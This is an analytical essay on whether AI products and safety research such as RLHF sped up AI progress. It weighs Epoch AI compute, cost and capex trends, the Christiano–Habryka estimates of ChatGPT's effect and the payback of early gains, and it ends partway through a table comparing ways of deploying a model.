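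People who favour withholding research point to RLHF, which safety researchers helped develop and which helped make chatbots popular. RLHF may have had much more commercial value than most research aimed directly at capabilities, so estimating safety researchers' effect from their numbers could badly underestimate it.

A few exceptional findings could cause nearly all the harm. If 99 safety papers each speed up AI by an hour and one speeds it up by three months, that one paper causes about 96 per cent of the acceleration. Withholding only that paper would be the best policy, but researchers would have to recognise it in advance, and even OpenAI failed to foresee how popular ChatGPT would be.

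The example of RLHF is also a weaker argument against publishing such methods than against developing or selling them. OpenAI's researchers worked on RLHF, so the company could have built ChatGPT without publishing anything about the method. Secrecy would mainly have delayed competitors' chatbots, and not by much if Christiano is right that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well.

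Anthropic argues that RLHF counts as safety research because later safety methods depended on it. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback from an AI that follows written principles. Anthropic also argues that methods that make models both safer and more useful give companies a reason to invest in safety. This argument may be right, but Anthropic has an interest in it because it sells models trained with these methods.

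Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing information about what models can do are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI, though he called this a wild guess. He expected policymakers and other outsiders to learn the most, because people at the leading laboratories already know their models well.

Laboratories already leave some safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it did publish most of its research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both statements appear in *On closed-door AI safety research*, which also discusses why companies might withhold safety work. Some results could help people misuse a model, and others are not worth writing up. A company may also want to be known as the only safe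 laboratory, or to avoid drawing attention to a problem it has not solved.

Secrecy for such reasons can do harm, because another company may release a model that it could have made safer with the withheld research. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement does not seem to cover methods for making models safer. If it did, it would keep those methods from the public but give them to the companies best able to turn another method like RLHF into a product.

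## What the growth figures show before and after ChatGPT

If products and investor hype sped up AI progress, training compute should have grown faster after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, because much of the new money went into chips. If they only kept growth from stalling, compute should have kept growing at its old rate even as training runs became too expensive for a research budget. If research determined the speed of progress, models could have improved faster without compute growing faster. More than one of these can be true, since products could have prevented a stall while researchers found better ways to use the chips.

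### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers used to train notable models. A model counts as notable if it was widely cited, set a record on a well-known test, was historically important or ran in a popular product. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly growth. In its detailed results, based on 428 models since 2010, it estimates that training compute grew 4.7-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2), slightly more than its headline figure of 4.4-fold.

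A straight line through 15 years of data can hide changes in pace. Epoch AI therefore tested other growth patterns on data up to May 2024, including a change in the growth rate, a sudden jump and continuous acceleration. None fitted the notable models reliably better than steady growth. When Epoch AI allowed one change in the growth rate, the best-fitting date was December 2018, four years before ChatGPT, but the plausible range was 2013 to 2023.

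Compute grew an estimated 4.4-fold a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Growth could therefore have been much slower than before or more than twice as fast, and Epoch AI says it cannot rule out an acceleration.

The trend is clearer for the largest models, meaning the top ten by compute when they came out. Growth in their compute slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used far less compute than was available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Beyond a certain size, models needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build. If this is right, the largest models depended on big investments several years before ChatGPT.

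Google had more reason than most companies to react to ChatGPT. Epoch AI checked whether Gemini Ultra, the large model Google released in December 2023, broke from the company's earlier trend in compute. It found no decisive evidence that it did, because the compute used to train Google DeepMind's top models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2012.

These data end too early for a proper test. Chips often arrive more than a year after a company orders them, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 over three months before it launched ChatGPT. Models from 2025 are better evidence. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare four very large models with GPT-3 and shows what steady growth of 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 would have produced.

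| Model | Released | Compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Multiple expected from steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 68 | 55 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 160 | 160 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1,100 | 880 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1,600 | 1,500 |

The two Grok models came out after Epoch AI had calculated the 4.2-fold rate, and both are close to that trend. The largest training run grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The trend does not appear to have become steeper, although the estimates for single models are rough and GPT-4's could be off by a factor of two.

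Both Grok models came from xAI, which relied on investors and had few customers. Without the Grok models, the largest run in the table would have been GPT-4.5, which was about a quarter below the expected level when OpenAI released it in February 2025. Investors' enthusiasm may therefore have kept the record on trend for part of 2025.

The estimates stop in September 2025 and are sparse for closed models before that. If compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would use about eight times as much as Grok 4, but no public estimate confirms that anybody has trained such a model. An Epoch AI overview updated in November 2026 still says that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

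The size of a company's largest training run has also become a less reliable measure of what it spends on AI. According to a rough estimate in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a third of the compute it used for GPT-4.5, although the company's total compute was growing quickly at the time.

### What the growth consisted of

The compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these grew from 2018 onwards for models in the top ten. Their shares of the growth in compute are measured in doublings and add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

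| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Plausible range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.5 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth Epoch AI measured directly, mainly because some figures are missing for some models. Developers also seem to use a slightly larger share of each chip's capacity every year, but Epoch AI had data on this for only 22 models and left it out.

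Money buys more chips directly. The number of chips accounts for about 48 per cent of the growth for the five largest models at any time, rather than the top ten, so money may matter most for the largest models.

Longer training also costs money, because the chips can't do other work in the meantime, but a developer can extend a run without buying anything new. This source of growth will run out first. If training times grow 1.53-fold a year, runs will go from three months to twelve in a little over three years. By the end of a twelve-month run, competitors would have newer methods and better chips.

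Faster chips come mostly from research at chip companies. AI laboratories benefit by buying the latest chips, and their purchases help pay for the next generation. This part of the growth therefore depends on both research and sales, and the figures give no way to separate their effects.

Developers use more chips and longer runs, so they pay for about 2.6 times as many hours of chip time each year. This increase accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth in compute.

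### Who could have paid

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 training runs. It counted electricity and only the value that the chips lost during the run, since developers can reuse them. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The more recent Epoch AI overview gives 3.5-fold. The table shows what the successors to a $100 million training run would cost at these growth rates.

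| Yearly growth in cost | Time until a run costs $1 billion | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | 3.3 years | $3.2 billion |
| 2.4-fold | 2.6 years | $8 billion |
| 2.9-fold | 2.2 years | $21 billion |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | $53 billion |

No university could pay $8 billion for one experiment, and few companies would without expecting to sell something. This is the main argument that products kept growth from stalling.

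The cost of a single training run understates the money needed, because someone has to buy the whole cluster first. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, but that the hardware cost $800 million. They found that hardware costs for frontier models had grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware cost would rise from GPT-4's $800 million to $5 billion after two years, $12.5 billion after three and $78 billion after five.

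Rich companies could have paid the first of these costs without a successful chatbot. More than half a year before ChatGPT came out, Google trained PaLM, a language model that used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and did not release it to the public at the time. According to Cottier and colleagues, OpenAI's spending on hardware for developing a model rose from about $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. OpenAI probably spent most of the $90 million before ChatGPT had any users.

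Large American companies also had plenty of cash. S&P Global (2026) reports that in 2021 those in the S&P 500 held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital investment. That was three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.

A company like Google might therefore have paid for a $5 billion cluster out of curiosity or caution, and perhaps for a $12.5 billion one. Any company would be very unlikely to pay $78 billion without customers or the expectation of them. If we count from GPT-4's release in March 2023, companies would have to pay these amounts in early 2025, early 2026 and early 2028. So if nobody had released a popular product, growth might not have stalled until 2026 or later.

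This weakens the argument as an explanation of past growth. The estimates of training compute end in 2025, when companies' older businesses could probably still have covered the cost. But a company that saw no market for language models might have stopped paying well before it ran out of money. Products probably matter more for the clusters that companies are paying for now than for the models in those estimates.

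### Capital spending since GPT-4

Capital spending rose much faster after 2022. The combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown about 70 per cent a year since GPT-4's release and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. If the trend holds, they will spend $770 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156.1 billion for the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion it had predicted, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027 if the trend continues.

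These companies cannot have been growing their capex at 70 per cent a year for long. They spent $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, four times as much as when GPT-4 was released, so the earlier figure was about $35 billion a quarter. If their capex had also grown 70 per cent a year before that release, they would have spent only about $2.5 billion a quarter in early 2018, which is less than Alphabet alone spent.

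The increase was also much larger than their ordinary growth would explain. Poleg finds in *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* that the five companies' capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. According to S&P Global, their share of all capital spending in the S&P 500 rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 30 per cent in 2025, and analysts expect it to reach 52 per cent by 2028.

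Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* notes that Amazon's total includes trucks, warehouses and satellites. It puts the combined total for the four largest spenders at $416 billion in 2025, up from $251 billion in 2024. But most of the money went into data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies in its count owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

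Capital spending could grow faster without the largest training runs also growing faster, because those runs had been a tiny part of it. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, about 0.6 per cent of the five companies' annual capital spending when the model came out. Training runs could therefore grow for years by using a larger share of a budget that hardly changed. The new spending mostly added capacity for other purposes, such as serving customers, and allowed for much larger runs later.

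Chip sales show a similar pattern. Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023, but the computing power of all AI chips sold has since grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. More money could not always buy more chips. Epoch AI found that high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into a finished unit, limited production in 2025.

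The largest training runs cannot keep growing four- or fivefold a year if the chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. After that, growth in their computing power would depend on total chip production, and the rapid improvement in models could slow.

### Faster progress from 2024

Although the largest training runs did not grow faster, the models began to improve faster. In Epoch AI's analysis of the top score on its Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025, the best-fitting line rose 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, roughly 90 per cent faster.

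The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and could have begun at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. The estimate depends on just 17 record-setting models, and the earliest scores are especially imprecise. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the bent line did better than a straight one in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

Equal gains in points on the index also need not be equal gains in ability. *General capability* compares the points to IQ points, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. On another scale, the acceleration could be larger or disappear. But growth in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete, also sped up in 2024, by about 40 per cent. The time horizon uses a different scale, so the index's scale probably doesn't fully explain the acceleration.

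The top score barely rose in the year after GPT-4. In the September 2026 version of its index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, the next model to set a record, 126.5. Investors were investing heavily in language models at the time, so the money either took more than a year to have an effect or went mostly to companies that were still catching up with OpenAI.

### Did research or new chips cause it?

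Reasoning models are the leading explanation for the speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. Progress sped up on three of the measures, and the best fit for those three used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

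The April 2024 date could still be consistent with this, even though OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September. The two parts of the line in the earlier analysis had to meet, so a sudden jump in September would move the meeting point earlier.

Models without reasoning also improved faster in 2024. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to an updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, reaching its high with GPT-4.5. A single trend line of 6 points a year does not show this change. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the flat period makes the later rise look steeper. Even so, reasoning research probably does not explain the whole speed-up.

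Chips that companies ordered in 2023 are another possible cause of the faster progress, since they would have arrived in time for it, in late 2023 and 2024. If larger training runs explain it, though, the models that improved most should have used much more compute. The next table combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with its September 2026 scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute, as a multiple of GPT-4's | Index score |
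|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.3 | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | January 2025 | 0.2 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 10 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 (reasoning) | July 2025 | 24 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 3 | 150.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute, and Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 with around eight times as much. Better methods must account for most of these differences.

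New chips could still have helped with experiments and with answering users' questions, since the table covers neither. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers started to use more reinforcement learning, let models reason at length and gave them more compute per answer, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes. The extra chips made all three easier.

The kinds of task that improved are more informative. The three measures that sped up are mostly mathematics and programming, where reasoning training works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though a general increase in compute should have helped there too. But WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real speed-up.

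### A temporary gain?

The faster progress might also be temporary. A laboratory can scale up a new training method very quickly while it uses little compute. If reasoning training starts at 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, a tenfold increase brings it to 10 per cent, and a second tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the laboratory's total compute, and progress slows unless researchers have found another way to improve models.

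Laboratories may have used up much of this room quickly. In its notes on Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. For Grok 4, released three months later, it assumes between 10 and 100 per cent.

If that were the full explanation, growth in the index should have slowed by 2026. It had not slowed by September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to earlier releases, predicted about 165. Newer methods may have produced further gains after the first easy ones. AI systems had also begun to do some of the research, but too late to explain the change in 2024.

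The 2024 speed-up is therefore better evidence that research speeds up AI than that products do. But OpenAI developed o1 after ChatGPT had made the company famous and attracted billions of dollars, and o1 might have taken longer with a smaller budget. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a company with much less money could train a reasoning model, although DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked.

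## How far one release moved the date, and how much is paid back later

Yearly growth figures are too coarse to show the effect of a single launch. Working out how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of ChatGPT requires estimating the extra investment, converting it into time and subtracting any slowdown it causes later. In early 2023 Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued over such an estimate. Nearly all their inputs were guesses, but they stated them clearly enough for others to check the steps.

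### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, on top of the effect of GPT-3. He pointed to the race between Google and Microsoft and to the rise in OpenAI's valuation. Christiano doubted that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, because much of that valuation came from GPT-4, the programming model Codex and the image generator DALL-E. Habryka replied that his figure covered the whole industry, including money Google shifted into AI internally.

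Christiano then asked how much total money was going into AI. For 2023, Habryka guessed about $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations, plus $100 billion to $400 billion inside companies like Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised Habryka was counting so broadly, and he was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had added a few per cent to a total of that size. They used this increase to estimate how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive.

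| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Habryka's guess |
| Investment added by ChatGPT | $10 billion | Habryka's guess |
| Increase in investment | 2–5% | Division |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 1–2 weeks | Christiano's guess |
| The same, if investment rises for one year only | Less than 1 week | Christiano's guess |
| Total effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano's guess |
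| Extra weight for money that goes directly towards AGI | 3–5 times | Habryka's guess |
| Total effect of releasing ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka's guess |

Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high and that $50 billion for all the large companies together was more likely. If four large companies each invested $50 billion in a year, and every $300,000 salary came with $600,000 of equipment, each company would have about 55,000 people working on AI. Each employed only about 100,000 to 200,000 people in total.

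Adding that figure to Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups would give a total of $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be about 7 per cent of it. A smaller total makes ChatGPT look more important, unless the $10 billion is also too high. It may be, because Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading the doubtful figure of 100 million users.

### Turning money into time

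Christiano did not explain how he got from 2–5 per cent to 1–2 weeks, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. If spending on AI doubles every year, a 5 per cent increase puts it at the level it would otherwise have reached 3.7 weeks later. The faster spending is already growing, the less time an extra few per cent saves:

**years gained = log(1 + increase) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)**

| Yearly growth in spending | Time gained from 2% more | Time gained from 5% more |
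|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 1.9 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| 2-fold | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 3-fold | 0.9 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 4-fold | 0.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |

Christiano's range fits spending that grows about threefold a year. But the calculation assumes that spending stays higher permanently and that progress depends only on spending. Money does not immediately produce more trained researchers or chip factories, so the true gain should be smaller, and much smaller if the extra money arrives only once. If spending doubles each year, a sum equal to 5 per cent of this year's total is little more than 1 per cent of the total two years later.

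Habryka's weighting, which counts the money that ChatGPT attracted as speeding up AGI three to five times as much as average AI investment, makes a large difference. He thought a good part of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and he had earlier guessed that such money speeds up AGI ten times as much as money for applications. By that guess, if 10 per cent of ordinary AI investment goes towards AGI, the average dollar has 19 per cent of the effect of a dollar that goes entirely towards AGI. Between about half and nearly all of the new money would then have to go towards AGI to justify his weighting. If 25 per cent of ordinary investment goes towards AGI, even new money that goes entirely towards AGI has only about three times the effect of the average.

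Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is higher because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense. He worried about the number of companies in that race at least as much as about the money.

GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and Christiano expected that it would have caused the same reaction among investors if ChatGPT had not come first. If he was right, ChatGPT moved investment forward by at most about 15 weeks and AGI by less, since chips and training take time whatever investors think. For Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks to be right, either GPT-4 would have had a weaker effect on its own, or ChatGPT started a race that would not otherwise have happened.

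### A few days for RLHF

Christiano also estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. His "wild" guess put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

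He called this a large effect in some sense. But he gave the number in an essay defending his decision to work on RLHF, so he had a reason to prefer a low one.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Half of 8–16 weeks is 4–8 weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's figure. Christiano counted only his own contribution to RLHF, which many other people also worked on, so the two estimates are not quite comparable. Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what would have happened without the early research. Habryka noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, had set up their own RLHF training. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, and thought that was long enough for competitors to have done the same if the idea had been obvious. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

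Christiano replied that RLHF had little commercial value while models were weak, so competitors had no reason to hurry. He expected somebody to adopt it as models improved. He thought John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good in any case. Habryka suspected that Schulman, who also cared about safety, might have held back if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

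### Months for Anthropic

A much larger estimate concerns a company rather than a product. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) suggested that a successful AI company that takes more care than its competitors could help avoid a catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A commenter objected that Anthropic, the obvious example, had already brought transformative AI forward by 3 to 5 months. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

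The commenter argued that OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. In mid-2023 no other company offered models as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have waited longer before its next release. Each new feature also pressured the other company to respond. When Anthropic let Claude read about 100,000 tokens at once, for example, OpenAI had to find something equally impressive. The commenter expected these effects to compound, which would make 3 to 5 months a lower bound.

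Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by as many months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but kept to its schedule for GPT-4, research would have continued. The companies already working on language models had enough money to go at nearly full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would then have been just as impressive and profitable.

Karnofsky compared two simple models of how investors behave. In the first, they take a set time to react after first seeing a good chatbot, so launching one three months earlier moves all later investment forward by three months. In the second, they respond to the best AI they can see, so ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between. An earlier launch also gets policymakers' attention sooner, and any resulting regulation could offset some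 of the speed-up.

The commenter's estimate of 3 to 5 months also seems high for Anthropic's effect over nine months, though it includes consequences still to come. If those consequences are small, the estimate implies that Anthropic was responsible for a third to more than half of all AI progress in that time, even though OpenAI and Google were larger and had been working on language models for longer.

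Karnofsky thinks one laboratory's effect on the date could easily be small. He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But readers need not trust his judgement about Anthropic to accept his reply to the commenter, and he conceded part of the objection. In mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration, but after ChatGPT came out, he thought one more competitor would add much less to it.

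simeon_c, who posts from the organisation SaferAI, made a similar estimate for a single model. He guessed that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, would bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months. He tentatively expected the effect on AGI to be larger than that, because each release attracts investment throughout the supply chain and convinces more people that AI is unlike other technologies. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 almost a year after Claude 3, but nobody knows when it would have done so without Claude 3.

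### Too many causes

Christiano objected to estimates like these because people also give a large share of the credit for AI investment to the founding of OpenAI, the transformer, the release of GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and Google's early decision not to build larger language models. If all these people are right, he argued, the causes together explain far more variation in investment than there is. He put his disagreement with Habryka down to temperament, since he tends to think underlying conditions determine how a technology develops, while Habryka sees more room for chance.

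Christiano later corrected the mathematics in Habryka's favour. If causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, but their effect sizes don't have to add up to the total variation. The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically is from its average, and the variance is its square. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it up or down by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² equals 100². These effects add up to $1 trillion, ten times the standard deviation, but most of them cancel out because some causes raise investment while others lower it.

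The correction makes Habryka's figure of $10 billion for ChatGPT easier to believe. He had guessed that AI investment varies by about 50 per cent from year to year and that products cause half of this, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of that. But if 50 per cent is the standard deviation and products cause half of the variance, their standard deviation is $71 billion to $177 billion, and ChatGPT accounts for only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the variance that products cause. Habryka accepted that he had been doing the maths "a bit wrong".

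Before the correction, Habryka thought 8 to 20 per cent was about right. He added that even 40 per cent would not seem crazy to him, because a few products tend to have most of the effect. That reasoning applies to ChatGPT, which he chose because it had been so successful, but not to an ordinary release.

Christiano's objection still has some force because the real causes are not independent. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3, which depended on the transformer, and Microsoft's investment depended on OpenAI's progress. If the hundred causes in the example have even a weak correlation of 0.1 with one another, each can move investment by only about $3 billion before the total exceeds $100 billion. When one event needs another, people can also credit each with the whole result, as in the industry whose two factors accounted for 143 per cent of its growth. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt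 claims that credit every major release with months of progress, though it does not refute any particular estimate.

### How a gain is lost again

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guesses that if better language-model agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, half a day of that gain will be lost later. He finds a loss of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models but far less on agents, so he expected investment in agents to rise quickly anyway and produce the same easy gains.

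A made-up example shows how this happens. Agents need twelve easy improvements. Without an early launch, laboratories find one a month for six months, until another product attracts more money. They then find three a month and finish after eight months in total. With an early launch, they find three a month from the start and finish after four months, which is four months earlier.

The next advance requires a much larger model, and the chips for it will come from a new factory that opens in month 14. If the launch does not change the opening date, both groups have to wait for the factory and the whole four-month lead disappears. If the extra demand opens the factory two months sooner, the laboratories keep two of their four months. They lose the other half of the gain, the same proportion as in Christiano's estimate.

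The lead disappears in this example because the launch sped up one part of AI development while another part stayed on its old schedule. Christiano also points out that payback must average zero over all forms of progress, because if everything happened one day earlier, so would AGI. He therefore expects positive payback where investment is low and could easily grow later, which includes most software work. He expects payback to be well below zero for more or better chips, meaning that a day gained now leads to further gains later.

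How much of a release's speedup is offset later also depends on how quickly somebody else would have made a similar advance. Christiano thinks that keeping an idea like RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting out of use gains especially little time. Such ideas need no factories or long preparation, so developers can adopt them very quickly once they become valuable.

As a longer-term example, he imagined that researchers had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early. He guessed that AI would then have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. The lead would have shrunk from ten years to about five, because the community would already have made the easy improvements and would have been paying for larger training runs.

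The net effect follows from the gross effect and the share that is paid back:

**net gain = gross gain × (1 − payback)**

Suppose a product brings AI progress forward by 90 days. If payback is 0.5, Christiano's central guess, AGI comes 45 days earlier. If payback is 0.9, AGI comes only 9 days earlier, and with no payback it comes the full 90 days earlier. If payback is −0.5, as it might be for an investment in chip production, AGI comes 135 days earlier. This calculation doesn't apply to Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks for ChatGPT, because he was already estimating the effect on AGI.

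### The case for momentum

Some of Christiano's critics argued that an early gain grows instead of shrinking. Progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out, they said, so even a small push at the start leads to dangerous AI much earlier. Someone pointed out in reply that the "small" push in the critics' graph was a third to a half of all the time remaining.

Exponential growth alone does not make a lead in time grow. If capability doubles every year and a discovery doubles it overnight, every later milestone comes one year sooner. The lead stays at one year even as the difference in capability keeps growing. In any model where the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, jumping ahead by one day's progress brings every later milestone forward by one day, even if growth keeps getting faster.

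Momentum and payback both depend on some part of the system responding with a delay. An early launch may persuade students to go into AI or a chip company to build a second factory. These investments take years to have an effect, but then they speed up every later step. The commenter who blamed Anthropic also mentioned AI that speeds up AI research, which could make an early gain more valuable if the feedback is strong enough.

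Christiano wrote in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research, that the question was not entirely straightforward, but that both theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly suggested that speeding up progress now would slow it later. He also thought that people who wanted to develop AI as fast as possible were already short of chips and trained scientists, so attracting more such people would have less and less effect.

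Formal growth models need an assumption about how investors respond to progress. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, spending on AI grows faster once AI can automate enough tasks. In GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model, investors anticipate the returns from automation, but expanding quickly costs them extra. Both models allow some momentum, because better AI attracts more money. But neither is well suited to estimating the effect of ChatGPT, because investors in these models respond to what AI can do or will be able to do, while ChatGPT mainly changed people's beliefs about those capabilities.

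### How long the chips can last

Christiano's argument about payback applies to chips in the short term. A laboratory that buys every available chip can train a much larger model next year. To repeat this, it needs chip makers to increase production, and then it needs new factories, so each step takes longer than the last.

An illustration from Epoch AI can help estimate when this limit might take effect. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year, while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40 per cent after about two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. Everyone else's compute would still grow 2.75-fold in the first year, but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth.

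Extending the illustration shows how much a successful product gains in the long run. Suppose the two companies would grow only 3.5-fold a year with weaker sales, and that their share cannot exceed 80 per cent on either path. The lead is how much longer they would take to reach the same amount of compute with weaker sales.

| Years from the start | Share with strong sales | Share with weaker sales | Lead from strong sales |
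|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 40% | 29% | 3 months |
| 4.8 | 80% | 42% | 6 months |
| 7 | 80% | 59% | 3 months |
| 9 | 80% | 80% | None |

The companies gain six months and then lose all of it, because strong sales only give them a larger share of the same chips. If the demand also increased world chip production, so that the world's compute grew 3.1-fold a year instead of threefold, the companies would have about a third more compute after nine years and would still be about three months ahead. Models trained during the lead might also help researchers make discoveries that outlast it, but the table doesn't include this effect.

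Small differences in growth change these dates a lot. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. If chips keep improving as before, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If the world total triples each year, a developer growing at that rate would take six and a half years to double its share.

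Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have little left to take from others, capital spending would have to more than double every year to maintain their fourfold growth, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8 per cent of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

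## When deploying early is wise

A release that brings advanced AI forward by a few weeks may still be worthwhile if people learn something important from it while they have time to act. How much they learn, and how much AI development speeds up, depends on whether the laboratory uses the model internally, demonstrates it, releases it to a few outside users or sells it widely.

| | Revenue | Rivalry | Public knowledge | Safety learning |
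|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | None directly | Little, unless word gets out | Little | Employees see how the model behaves in their own work |
| Demonstration | None directly, but it can attract investors | Strong if the results are impressive | People see what the model does on chosen tasks | Outsiders can react but cannot test |
| Release to a few | Usually small | Moderate, since rivals tend to find out | Depends on what the users may publish | Experts can look for faults before most people have access |
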